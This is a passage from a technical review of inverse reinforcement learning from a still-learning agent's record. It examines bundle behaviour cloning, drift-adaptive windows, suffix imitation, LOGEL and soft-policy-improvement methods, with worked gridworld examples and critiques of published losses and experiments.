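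The main difficulty is probably that the agent's action probabilities change from one trajectory to the next within a bundle, rather than dependence between states. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem already allows each state to depend on everything that came before it, but it requires the agent to use the same action probabilities whenever it is in the same state. The average policy $\pi^{1:B}$ didn't generate any of the data, so the guarantee needs an extra argument before it applies. If the probabilities change only slightly, the guarantee should still hold approximately.

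Sivakumar and colleagues tried to test the assumption. They doubled the number of trajectories in each bundle and skipped every other state-action pair, which kept the number of pairs at 225 while making the data less dependent. They then inferred a reward from the resulting clones and trained a new agent on it. That agent still reached the goal, but it earned an average reward of 54.6, compared with 57.8 under the ordinary procedure. The lower score is hard to interpret because the larger bundles also mix twice as many policies. Skipping pairs within a trajectory also doesn't make the policies independent.

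The proof also assumes that the average policy weights every policy in the bundle equally in every square. Pooled data weight each policy by how often it visits the square. Suppose a bundle contains equal numbers of trajectories from two policies. The earlier policy enters the centre square in 90 per cent of its runs and moves right from it with probability 0.4. The later one enters it in 10 per cent of its runs and moves right with probability 0.8. The uniform average is 0.6, but nine tenths of the recorded visits come from the earlier policy, so the clone learns a probability of 0.44.

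Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) show in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that if an agent uses a different policy in each run, a single memoryless policy can reproduce its overall visits to every state-action pair. In each state, that policy's probability of taking an action is the fraction of all visits to the state in which the agent took that action. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) merges policies in the same way, because expected return is linear in a policy's visits but generally not in its action probabilities.

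Theorem 1 is loose enough to still hold after the correction. Every policy in the bundle is within $(B-1)\epsilon$ of the first, so any weighted average of them is too. The visits in the pooled data are a plain average of the policies' visits, so the visitation term also remains valid.

A clone that matches the visits may still produce different trajectories. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives the example of a demonstrator on a line of 1,000 positions who picks left or right at random at the start and keeps going that way. The demonstrator always reaches an end of the line in time. The data contain as many moves left as right, so a memoryless clone wanders back and forth and sometimes runs out of time. Consecutive policies in a short bundle are too similar to cause such an extreme mismatch, but the problem grows as the bundle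 gets longer.

### What statisticians know about drift

Choosing the bundle size is a version of the older problem of learning from a source that changes while the data come in. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes the usual approach. The learner uses only the $r$ most recent observations and balances a statistical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{r}$ against a drift error proportional to $r\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest change from one observation to the next.

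An observer estimating an agent's action probabilities in one square faces exactly this problem. For a distribution over $k$ outcomes, Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, gives the best window and the resulting error in total variation distance, leaving out constant factors:

$$r \approx \left(\frac{k}{\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{error} \approx (k\Delta)^{1/3}$$

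No method can do better than this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. More data don't help beyond a certain point, because the extra observations are too old to be relevant.

Theorem 1 is weaker. Its bound on the squared distance grows with the square root of the drift, so its bound on the distance grows with the fourth root. For a drift of 0.0001, the fourth root is 0.1 and the cube root is 0.046. The visitation term causes the difference, because without it the sampling and mixing terms would balance at the cube-root rate. In the case with longer runs, the best bundle would then contain 178 trajectories instead of eight, and the bound would be 0.0019 instead of 0.054. A sharper treatment of the visitation term is therefore worth finding.

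The window formula also suggests that the best bundle size varies between squares. With three actions and a drift of 0.00013 per trajectory, the best window for the top-left square, where every run starts, is about 550 visits, or at most 550 trajectories. If the agent enters a square only once in ten runs, its policy there changes ten times as much between visits, so the best window is about 120 visits, spread over 1,200 trajectories. If the agent instead learns everything about the top-left square within 100 trajectories, the drift there is 0.0067 and the best window shrinks to about 40 visits. Sivakumar and colleagues use bundles of 15 trajectories throughout, but an observer could use wider bundles for rarely visited squares and narrower ones for periods of fast learning.

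Most work on drift estimates the latest distribution, using only earlier data, but an observer with a complete record can use data from both before and after the policy being estimated. In a bundle of 15, the policies are on average seven updates from the first but only 3.7 from the middle one. Treating the clone as an estimate of the middle policy therefore roughly halves the drift error without requiring more data. If the agent changes at a steady rate in one direction, the errors from before and after mostly cancel.

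Faster rates are possible when the observer only wants to know the agent's preferred action. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for classifiers that assign one of two labels to each example. If the labels can be wrong in arbitrary ways, the lowest achievable error above the unavoidable minimum grows with the cube root of the drift. If a classifier in the chosen class fits the labels perfectly at every moment, the error grows with the square root of the drift, because the statistical error then shrinks like $1/r$ instead of $1/\sqrt{r}$.

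Ma, Cao and colleagues show that the square-root rate holds under Massart noise, where each label is wrong with a probability that may vary but stays below a fixed bound under one half. However, the method that achieves this rate takes exponential time in general. For linear classifiers whose examples keep a minimum distance from the boundary, they found an efficient method with a cube-root rate, and strong evidence that no efficient method can do better. These results are relevant to an agent that usually picks its favourite action, but they don't help an observer who needs the probabilities of the other actions.

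### Letting the data set the window

All these formulas depend on the drift, which the observer doesn't know. Mazzetto and Upfal's procedure chooses a window without knowing it. The procedure starts with the latest observation and repeatedly doubles the window, each time comparing the estimate from the latest $r$ observations with the one from the latest $2r$. If sampling error could explain the difference, it continues. Otherwise, it stops and uses the latest $r$. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, apart from a very slowly growing logarithmic term.

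The constants matter for a record as small as the gridworld's. With three actions and 95 per cent confidence, a rough calculation suggests that the test can't detect any change in a square until the window holds about 300 visits to it. An observer with five visits per square in each bundle would have to pool about 60 bundles to reach that number.

Mazzetto improves the procedure by estimating the sampling error from the data. The standard estimate is proportional to $\sqrt{k/r}$, which is too high for an agent that nearly always does the same thing. If the agent's action probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the data-based estimate is about 30 per cent smaller. The procedure also works when the set of outcomes is unknown or changes over time, which would be useful for agents with very many possible actions. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang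 and colleagues, 2025) reaches optimal error rates without an explicit window. Its method uses wavelets to break a signal down into changes at different time scales, then removes the changes that look like noise.

The guarantees of Mazzetto and Upfal, and those of Mazzetto alone, require independent observations. A learner violates this requirement because what happens in one run affects how it behaves in the next, so treating each trajectory as a single observation would not help.

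Another reason to be careful with any window that is best for one policy is that the observer in bundle behaviour cloning needs the difference between neighbouring clones, so the drift is the signal. At a drift of 0.00013 per trajectory, the agent's probabilities change by only 0.002 between one bundle of 15 and the next. Even in the top-left square, with 15 visits per bundle, the sampling error in the difference between two frequencies is about 0.18. With bundles of 500, the change would be 0.067 and the sampling error 0.03, but the record would yield only ten clones.

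An observer can compensate for noisy differences by combining many of them, which may be why small bundles worked at all. Sivakumar and colleagues could begin to make out the reward's shape from the first 50 of their 333 clones, which cover 750 trajectories. The agent may also have changed much faster than average during that period.

### Cloning only the late data

An observer who can wait may not need a series of clones. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards* (2026), Kong, Zhang and Shen discard the early part of the record and train one clone on the rest, a method they call suffix imitation.

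The setting is a contextual bandit, which is simpler than the gridworld. In each round, the learner sees a new set of options, each described by a list of numbers called features. It picks one and receives a reward, and its choice has no effect on later rounds. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the chosen option's features. The observer sees the options and choices but not the rewards, and tries to recover the weights.

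The discarded rounds are the burn-in. If the record has $N$ rounds and the burn-in leaves $L$ of them, the observer's expected loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{\frac{d \ln K \cdot \ln L + \ln(1/\delta)}{L}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $K$ is the number of options, $C$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is an upper limit on the probability that the learner does not pick the best option after the burn-in. This limit must be below one half for every set of options, which is the Massart noise condition again, and must not rise as the burn-in gets longer.

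A longer burn-in lowers $\eta$ but leaves fewer rounds. Suppose discarding 3,981 of 10,000 rounds brings $\eta$ down from 0.4 to 0.1. The factor $1/(1-2\eta)$ falls from 5 to 1.25, while losing the data raises the square root by about 29 per cent, so the bound is less than a third of what it was. If the learner was reliable from the start, the same burn-in would waste data.

Kong and colleagues show that the burn-in needs little tuning in the long run. They assume that the learner's total losses grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds and that every wrong choice loses at least some fixed amount, so the learner's error rate falls towards zero. With a burn-in of $N^\alpha$ rounds, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the observer's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that sees every reward typically improves at the same rate.

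The argument from total losses to the noise condition is slightly incomplete. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee an error rate below one half for every set of options, because the learner could remain unreliable on a few unusual sets.

In the experiments, two standard bandit algorithms, LinUCB and LinTS, chose among 200 options with 50 features over 10,000 rounds. The observer's error was high with no burn-in, fell as the burn-in grew, and rose again when too little data remained. Without a burn-in, the observer's estimate of the weights was consistently worse than the learner's own. With the best burn-in it was about as good or slightly better, but finding that burn-in meant checking each candidate against the true weights, which a real observer can't do. A fixed burn-in of $N^{0.9}$ rounds, or 3,981 out of 10,000, did poorly on short records. On long ones it clearly beat no burn-in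 and came close to the best one. The options had random features, so there was no minimum gap in reward between the best two. The method evidently works despite some violation of its assumptions.

An observer can't check the noise condition directly without knowing which option is best, so Kong and colleagues checked whether the learner became more predictable. They split the record into ten periods and trained a separate clone on each. Accuracy on held-out choices was about 10 percentage points higher in the last three periods than in the first three. For a clone trained on the last 30 per cent of the record, the rate of agreement with the learner was also about 21 percentage points higher in late rounds than in early ones. We would expect these results if the condition held, but a learner that had settled on a bad habit would also become more predictable.

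Suffix imitation avoids the limits on learning under drift because its target, the best option in each round, depends only on the fixed weights. Every additional late round is therefore useful even though the learner's policy changes, and the error can shrink to zero. An observer trying to estimate the policy at round 500 gets no such benefit from round 9,000.

The method is less promising for the gridworld. A bandit learner sees new random options in every round, so its late choices still reveal how it weighs every feature, whereas a trained gridworld agent keeps to one route. Discarding the early record would also remove most of the policy changes that bundling is meant to capture.

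## Reading the reward from how the clones' parameters change

An observer who has a series of clones can look for the reward that would have moved the learner's parameters from each clone to the next. This requires an assumption about how the learner turns rewards into parameter changes. LOGEL and bundle behaviour cloning both assume that the learner follows the policy gradient.

### Solving for the reward weights

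Ramponi and colleagues write LOGEL's reward as a weighted sum of features, $\phi(s,a)$, and the observer must find the weights, $\omega$. In their gridworld, the features record which of five coloured areas the agent is in, so each weight is the reward for being in one area.

The expected return is then a weighted sum too, because it depends only on how often the agent meets each feature. If $\psi(\theta)$ is the expected discounted count of each feature under the policy with parameters $\theta$, the return is $J = \omega^\top \psi(\theta)$. A learner that follows the policy gradient with step size $\alpha_t$ therefore changes its parameters by

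$$\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t \, \nabla\psi_t \, \omega$$

The matrix $\nabla\psi_t$ has a row for each policy parameter and a column for each feature. Each entry is the rate at which the feature's expected count changes as the parameter increases.

Suppose the policy has two parameters and the grid has a blue area worth 7 and an orange area worth −3. Increasing the first parameter raises the expected count per unit by 0.5 for blue and 0.2 for orange. For the second parameter, the increases are 0.1 and 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, the first parameter changes by $0.1 \times (0.5 \times 7 - 0.2 \times 3) = 0.29$ and the second by $0.1 \times (0.1 \times 7 - 0.4 \times 3) = -0.05$. An observer who knows everything except the two rewards has two equations in two unknowns, and the only solution is 7 and −3.

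Real policies usually have more parameters than there are features, and the record contains many learning steps, so the observer has more equations than unknowns. With estimated quantities, no set of weights will satisfy all of them exactly. LOGEL takes the weights with the smallest total squared error, for which there is a closed formula:

$$\hat\omega = \left(\sum_t \alpha_t^2 \, \nabla\psi_t^\top \nabla\psi_t\right)^{-1} \sum_t \alpha_t \, \nabla\psi_t^\top \Delta_t$$

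The inverse exists only if the features vary separately. If every change that takes the agent through the orange area more often also takes it through the blue area more often, in a fixed proportion, the observer can find the combined effect of the two rewards but not the effect of each. Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on large weights in such cases. This gives a definite answer, but the way it divides the effect between the two rewards depends on the penalty.

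The observer can estimate $\nabla\psi$ from trajectories without seeing any rewards:

$$\nabla\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \sum_{l \le t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_l|s_l)\right]$$

The clone supplies the score functions, and the recorded states and actions supply the features. The inner sum links each feature to every action that came before it, so an early move that leads to the blue area ten steps later counts. Observing more learning steps only partly compensates for a noisy estimate of this matrix. In Ramponi and colleagues' error bound, one term shrinks only with more trajectories per policy, regardless of the number of learning steps.

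### What the gradient assumption adds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a weaker assumption, that the learner is no-regret, meaning that its average reward approaches that of the best fixed policy, with no restriction on how it gets there. They prove that for any method of predicting the reward, there is some no-regret learner for which the total prediction error grows in proportion to time. The observer can still learn which action is best. If it predicts that the learner's latest action in each state is the best one, its total error is little more than that of the learner itself.

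Suppose an agent has two moves, which are worth 1 and 0 in one world and 1 and 0.5 in another. A learner that always picks the first move has no regret in either world, so an observer can't tell the worlds apart from its behaviour. A policy-gradient learner that starts out choosing each move half the time will shift towards the first move twice as fast in the first world. An observer who knows the step size can therefore infer something about the size of the reward from the speed of learning.

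### Unknown step sizes

LOGEL can estimate the step sizes along with the reward. The observer starts with a guess, solves for the reward weights, then holds those fixed and solves for each step size:

$$\hat\alpha_t = \max\left(\alpha_{\min}, \; \frac{(\nabla\psi_t \, \omega)^\top \Delta_t}{\lVert \nabla\psi_t \, \omega \rVert^2}\right)$$

The fraction measures how far the parameters moved in the direction that the current reward estimate predicts. The observer repeats the two calculations until the results converge. A small positive minimum, $\alpha_{\min}$, rules out negative step sizes. Without it, a reward and its negative would fit equally well, because a positive step along the gradient of one is a negative step along the gradient of the other.

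Even with the minimum, doubling every weight and halving every step size leaves the predicted changes the same. In the example above, rewards of 14 and −6 with a step size of 0.05 would produce the same movement. The observer therefore finds the rewards only up to a common scale, and Ramponi and colleagues normalise the weights before comparing them with the true ones. The formula also fails when the predicted gradient is zero, which happens when the learner has stopped improving. Clones from after that point add no information for this method.

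### How well LOGEL worked

Ramponi and colleagues first tested the formula on a gridworld whose five areas had rewards of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer knew the true parameters of a learner using G(PO)MDP, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and estimated only the gradient matrix. With enough trajectories, the observer could recover the weights from one learning step. With five trajectories of 20 steps for each policy, the estimates were noisy, but combining several learning steps compensated for the noise. The part of the error that more learning steps cannot remove did not seem to matter in practice.

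In the second gridworld test, the observer had to clone the policies of four learners. Only the one using G(PO)MDP followed the policy gradient. The other three used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and soft policy improvement and soft value iteration, which keep the policy partly random while improving it. LOGEL recovered useful weights for all four. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more learning steps than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration.

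The next tests used two simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine: Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target, and Hopper, a single leg that hops forward. Both learned by proximal policy optimization, which differs from the update rule LOGEL assumes. The observer saw only learning steps 10 to 20, because the earlier ones were too noisy, and then trained a new agent on the inferred reward. Ramponi and colleagues measured that agent's performance under the true reward.

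| Method | Reacher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| LOGEL | Good reward, but slower learning | Good reward |
| Jacq and colleagues' method | No failure reported | Failed |
| T-REX | Failed | Good reward |

T-REX learns a reward from trajectories ranked from worst to best. Here the observer ranked them by time, assuming that later ones were better.

LOGEL had an advantage in these tests because the observer chose its features with the task in mind. For Hopper, the features were the distance moved since the last step and the squared size of the action. The standard Hopper reward consists of forward speed, a small penalty on the squared action and a bonus for staying upright, so the features already covered most of the reward. The other two methods had to learn a neural network reward. Ramponi and colleagues also call the comparison with T-REX unfair, since T-REX was not designed for this problem.

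A preliminary driving test allows a direct comparison of the weights. A simulated car learned to join a busier road by adjusting the parameters of a set of driving rules. These rules aren't differentiable, so the observer cloned them with a linear policy and then applied LOGEL to ten learning updates.

| Feature | True weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
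| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Crash | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

Ramponi and colleagues describe the two sets of weights as quite similar. Crashes have the largest weight in both, but the ratios between the weights differ a great deal. If the time feature equals 1 at each decision step, avoiding a crash is worth a delay of about 590 steps under the true reward and only 24 under the inferred one. A car trained on the inferred reward might take risks that the original driver wouldn't.

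Like the gridworld test with four learners, the driving test contradicts the remark by Sivakumar and colleagues that LOGEL's experiments needed no cloning.

### Replacing the features with a neural network

Sivakumar and colleagues object that good features are hard to choose, and that a poor choice can skew the reward towards some states. They instead use a neural network, written here as $\hat R(s)$, that takes a state and outputs its reward. The network has two layers and 20 hidden units.

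To train it, the observer draws 100 state-action pairs at random from the whole record and compares two quantities for each. One is the parameter change that the pair should have caused, given the network's current reward for the next state. The other is the actual difference between the last-layer weights of the clone for that bundle and the next clone. The observer adjusts the reward network to bring the two closer together and repeats this 5,000 times. The published loss is

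$$\text{loss} = \sum \left( \hat R(s_{t+1}) \, \gamma^t \, \nabla \pi_{\psi_k}(a_t|s_t) - (\psi_{k+1} - \psi_k) \right)$$

This can't be exactly the loss they used. The expression in brackets is a list of numbers, one for each weight, but a loss has to be a single number, so they presumably squared the entries and added them up. Without the squares, the observer could also lower the loss forever by making the entries more negative.

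The formula contains the gradient of the probability, $\nabla\pi$, where the agent's update has the gradient of the log-probability, though this may only be a misprint. The two differ by a factor of $\pi(a|s)$. If the code follows the formula, the inferred reward for a move would be too large by a factor of $1/\pi(a|s)$, which is 10 for a move the agent makes 10% of the time and 1.1 for one it makes 90% of the time. The same square would also seem to have different rewards depending on where the agent entered it from.

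The learning rate is also missing, which scales every inferred reward down by the same factor of 0.00075. Sivakumar and colleagues normalise the rewards afterwards, so neither this omission nor their assumption of a known learning rate affects the final map.

### One difference, many updates

A more serious problem is that the loss compares the effect of one state-action pair with a change that many pairs produced together. The agent in this experiment updates its parameters at every step, so about 225 updates separate one clone from the next.

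Normalising doesn't fully correct the clones' differences, because how much too large they are depends on how often the agent made each move. It would work if every difference were 225 times too large. Suppose the policy is a table with separate entries for each square, and two moves from different squares lead to equal rewards. If the agent makes the first move 15 times in a bundle and the second once, the entries for the first square change about 15 times as much. The loss compares that whole change with a single pair, so the inferred reward is also about 15 times as large. In a neural network, all the squares share the last-layer weights, so the effects of different moves also mix.

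It would be better to add up the predicted changes over the bundle before comparing them with the observed difference:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_k \left\lVert \alpha \sum_{(s_t,a_t) \in b_k} \gamma^t \hat R(s_{t+1}) \, \nabla \log \pi_{\psi_k}(a_t|s_t) - (\psi_{k+1} - \psi_k) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $b_k$ is the $k$-th bundle. This version has the same structure as LOGEL's least-squares problem. The 333 clones give 332 differences of 48 weights each, or 15,936 equations, for 49 unknown rewards. Many of the equations overlap, but the observer would still have far more than enough of them if the clones were accurate. A clone best represents the middle of its bundle, so the inner sum should run from the middle of one bundle to the middle of the next.

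In the centre square, the probabilities of moving right, down and left are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the rewards for those moves are −2, −3 and −5, the average reward under the policy is −2.6. In a table policy, the expected change in each move's entry is the learning rate times the move's probability times the gap between its reward and this average. The expected changes are therefore $0.36\alpha$ for right, $-0.12\alpha$ for down and $-0.24\alpha$ for left. They sum to zero because they depend only on gaps from the average, so they cannot reveal the average reward itself.

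If all three squares were worth 10 points more, the expected changes would be exactly the same. Over many visits, the observer therefore learns how the moves compare with each other. The overall level affects only the random departures from the expected change, which errors in the clones would easily hide. Losing the overall level is probably harmless in this grid. Comparisons from different squares overlap, which should leave only one unknown constant for the whole map, and adding a constant to every square doesn't change the best policy when all runs have the same length.

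### When the multiplier is not the reward

Both versions of the loss recover the number that multiplies the score function in the agent's update. That number is the next square's reward only because Sivakumar and colleagues assume a simplified form of REINFORCE. The standard form, as in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), multiplies the score function by the return from that step onwards minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists other choices for the multiplier, including the trajectory's total reward and the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

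The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a route of twelve moves crosses eleven squares worth −3 each and ends at a goal worth 20. Ignoring discounting, the return from the first move onwards is −13, and it rises by 3 with each move, reaching 17 for the move into the last square before the goal. An observer who took these multipliers for rewards would conclude that a square with a penalty of 3 was worth 17 points. The resulting map would lead a new agent to the goal, since values rise along the way, but it would be useless if someone moved the goal. The multipliers also change as the agent improves, so no single map can fit all the bundles.

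An observer who knows that the learner uses returns can correct for this. The observer sees all the states in each trajectory, so in the loss they can replace $\hat R(s_{t+1})$ with the discounted sum of the inferred rewards from that step on:

$$\hat R(s_{t+1}) + \gamma \hat R(s_{t+2}) + \gamma^2 \hat R(s_{t+3}) + \dots$$

The reward network then has to learn rewards that add up to the right returns. LOGEL already does something equivalent, because its gradient matrix links each feature to all the earlier actions. A baseline that depends only on the state needs no correction on average, for the same reason that adding 10 points to every move had no effect in the centre square. So the restriction to immediate rewards is a choice by Sivakumar and colleagues, not a limit on what an observer can infer from clones. But the observer has to know, or guess, which multiplier the learner uses.

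### Recovering the return directly

Some researchers try to recover the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters, rather than individual rewards. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, considers an observer who watches a series of learners, each starting from random parameters and following noisy gradients. The observer divides each parameter change by an assumed step size to get the gradient at that point.

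The observer then moves a point of their own through parameter space, using the learners' gradients and some added random noise. A gradient counts for more if the learner's parameters were close to the observer's current point. In the long run, the point spends more time where the return is high. Its density at parameters $x$ approaches

$$p(x) \propto e^{cJ(x)}$$

so the logarithm of the density gives the return $J$ up to an additive constant. The factor $c$ is the ratio of the learner's step size to the observer's assumed one. An observer who doesn't know the learner's step size can therefore find the return only up to scale, as with LOGEL.

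Weighting gradients by closeness is awkward in practice, because counting only very close gradients leaves few to use, while counting distant ones makes the estimate lose detail. Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026), in *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this weighting with a technique from the study of random processes. They rewrite the gradient at a chosen point as a ratio of two ordinary averages over the learners' paths, none of which needs to pass through that point. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ independent paths.

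These methods make no assumption about features, and the learner may use returns or any other unbiased estimate of the gradient. But they are hard to combine with clones. Krishnamurthy and Snow's observer sees the learner's parameters and the first and second derivatives of its objective. Clones would only approximate the parameters, and derivatives calculated from them would be even less accurate. The gridworld record also contains only one learner on one path, whereas these methods rely on many restarts. A policy's return, like a clone, also depends on the environment in which the observer collected the data.

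### Results on the seven-by-seven grid

Sivakumar and colleagues present their main result as a pair of colour maps, one of the true reward and one of the inferred reward, both normalised. The inferred map correctly shows the goal in the bottom-right corner and picks out the squares on the best route. They then trained new agents on the inferred rewards and compared their scores with that of an agent trained on the true reward:

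| Network used for the clones | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None (agent trained on the true reward) | 57.5 ± 4.2 |
| 2 layers, 16 hidden units (same as the agent) | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| The same, with every other pair skipped | 54.6 ± 1.8 |
| 2 layers, 8 hidden units | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
| 2 layers, 24 hidden units | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| 2 layers, 32 hidden units | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| 3 layers, 16 hidden units | 52.2 ± 3.0 |
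| 5 layers, 16 hidden units | 54.9 ± 1.3 |

The scores exceed the goal's 20 points, so the agent evidently earns those points again on every move it stays there. An agent that takes the shortest route reaches the goal on its twelfth move and can stay for three more, which earns 80 points. The eleven squares on the way cost at least 2 points each, so the highest possible score is 58. The best scores in the table are so close to 58 that practically every square on some route must cost 2, the smallest penalty on the grid.

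An agent that knew where the goal was but nothing about the penalties would take an arbitrary twelve-move route, and would score about 41.5 if the penalties average 3.5. The reward estimated from the clones with 32 hidden units therefore gives a score only about a third of the way from 41.5 to the score of the best route.

Sivakumar and colleagues attribute the lower scores to large differences between the clone's network and the agent's. The results only partly fit this explanation. The agent's network has two layers, but clones with five layers scored better than clones with three. Halving the number of hidden units did not lower the score, while doubling it gave the worst score. Chance may have affected the results, for example through the random weights of the first clone.

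Somewhat surprisingly, the mismatched networks worked. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) and *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) explain that even networks of the same size can have different weights and the same output. When the clone has 8 or 24 hidden units, they can't even be paired up with the agent's 16. The weight differences must still have reflected which moves were becoming more likely, and this was apparently enough to find the best route.

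It is also unclear how an agent that learns only from the next reward could score so highly. The agent's route includes six moves to the right, and at least three of them start from a −2 square. Moving back to that square would earn as much immediately as moving on, so such an agent has no reason to continue towards the goal. Yet the agent trained on the true reward scored 57.5. Its network may have learned to prefer moving right in some squares and carried this over to others. Or the code may have used the return instead of the next reward, in which case the inferred map would be closer to a map of values than of rewards.

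### Early data, uncertainty and bundle size

Sivakumar and colleagues claim that an observer need not wait for the agent to finish learning. Their most direct support is the rough map they inferred from the first 50 bundles (15 per cent of the record), though they did not train a new agent on it. Early bundles may be especially informative, because the agent still wanders over most of the grid and its policy is far from settled. A map inferred from 50 bundles at the end of training would be a useful comparison.

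To measure uncertainty, they trained the reward network ten times and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for each square. The intervals were narrower for squares that the agent visited more often. All ten networks probably used the same clones, in which case the intervals reflect only the randomness in training the reward network. An error in the clones or the loss would affect all ten in the same way, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the estimated reward for that square is right.

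Sivakumar and colleagues chose their bundle size by plotting the size of the clones' last-layer weights. This changed faster from bundle to bundle when the bundles were larger, so they concluded that large bundles may violate their assumption that drift is small.

The agent's drift doesn't depend on how the observer bundles the data. Larger bundles are also further apart in time, so their clones should differ more even if the agent changes very slowly. As the paper acknowledges, the size of the weights is no substitute for the policy. An observer could just as easily compare the clones' action probabilities directly.

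### Missing comparisons

Sivakumar and colleagues ran no other method on their grid. They compared bundling with ordinary behaviour cloning only in theory, and did not test LOGEL, or the method of Jacq and colleagues, or standard IRL on the late trajectories.

LOGEL would have been an easy baseline to include. They argue against it because features are hard to choose, but a grid with 49 squares can have one feature per square, and a weighted sum of those can represent any reward that depends only on the square. An even simpler baseline would be to count how often the agent visits each square late in training. A map of these counts would also highlight the goal and the squares on the best route, without any clones.

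The scores of the new agents can't show whether the inferred reward is correct. If every square off the best route had a penalty of 100 instead of 2 to 5, an agent would still follow that route and score 58. Sivakumar and colleagues could check for such errors by walling off a square on the route, training one agent on the true reward and another on the inferred one, and comparing the detours they take. They could also report the numerical error for each square, which would show whether the map is accurate away from the route.

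## Reading the reward from the clones' action probabilities

An observer who compares clones by their action probabilities doesn't need their weights to match, but must assume that the agent chooses actions by a softmax, so that an action's probability reflects its value. The observer needs two successive clones to work out a reward if the agent is still learning, but only one if its policy has settled.

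### Soft policy improvement

Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner earns a bonus for acting randomly. In each state it receives the reward plus $\tau H$, where $H$ is the entropy of its policy there. The temperature $\tau$ is $1/\beta$ in the earlier softmax formula. If the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, it can expect

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a') - \tau \ln \pi(a'|s')\right]$$

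where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The last term is the bonus, since $-\ln \pi$ averages out to the entropy.

In a soft policy improvement, the learner works out these values for its current policy $\pi_1$ and then switches to a softmax over them:

$$\pi_2(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\tau}}{Z(s)}$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The values are calculated as if the learner will keep acting as badly as before, so one improvement doesn't make it an expert. Repeated improvements lead to the best policy for the reward plus the bonus.

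### Working backwards from two policies

Taking logarithms of the last formula gives

$$\tau \ln \pi_2(a|s) = Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) - \tau \ln Z(s)$$

The observer gets the left-hand side from the second clone and therefore knows the value of every action up to an unknown constant that depends only on the state.

This unknown amount does not change which policy is best. Adding some $f(s)$ to the value of every action in each state has the same effect as changing the reward to $r(s,a) + f(s) - \gamma \mathbb{E}[f(s')]$, which is a case of reward shaping. The agent gains $f(s)$ in each state and loses $\gamma f(s')$ for the state it moves to. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the $f$ of the starting state, which no action can affect.

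So $\tau \ln \pi_2$ is exactly the value of each action under a shaped version of the reward, $\bar r$, for a learner that follows $\pi_1$. Putting it into the equation for $Q$ gives

$$\tau \ln \pi_2(a|s) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[\tau \ln \pi_2(a'|s') - \tau \ln \pi_1(a'|s')\right]$$

The next action $a'$ comes from $\pi_1$. On average, $\ln \pi_1 - \ln \pi_2$ is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much they differ. Rearranging gives Jacq and colleagues' Theorem 2:

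$$\bar r(s,a) = \tau \ln \pi_2(a|s) + \tau\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_1(\cdot|s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot|s')\right)\right]$$

Suppose a gridworld learner starts by choosing each of three moves a third of the time. After one improvement, its probabilities in the centre square are 0.6 for right, 0.3 for down and 0.1 for left. The probabilities change in the same way in the square to the right but stay the same in the square below. With $\tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, the shaped reward is −0.27 for moving right and −1.20 for moving down, a difference of 0.93.

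The log-probabilities alone would give a difference of 0.69. The extra 0.24 comes from the KL term for the square to the right, where the old policy had more room for improvement. Moving right was the better option even though the learner would have acted badly from that square, so the immediate reward must have been higher than the estimate from the log-probabilities alone.

The observer needs to know the discount factor and where each action leads. The temperature only sets the scale of the result. If the true reward depends only on the state, the observer can also look for a state-only reward and a function $f$ that together reproduce $\bar r$. In a deterministic environment, this gives the true reward up to a constant.

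### Reconciling many pairs of clones

Each pair of neighbouring clones gives a reward with its own shaping. With perfect clones, an observer could average these rewards, because an average of shaped rewards is still a shaped version of the true one. This fails if the batches cover different squares, because each entry in the average would then come from a different set of pairs, and the leftover shaping terms would no longer cancel along a run.

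Jacq and colleagues' algorithm instead fits a single reward $r$ to all the pairs, along with a separate shaping function $f_k$ for each pair:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_k \sum_{(s,a,s') \in D_k} \left( \bar r_k(s,a,s') - r(s,a) - f_k(s) + \gamma f_k(s') \right)^2$$

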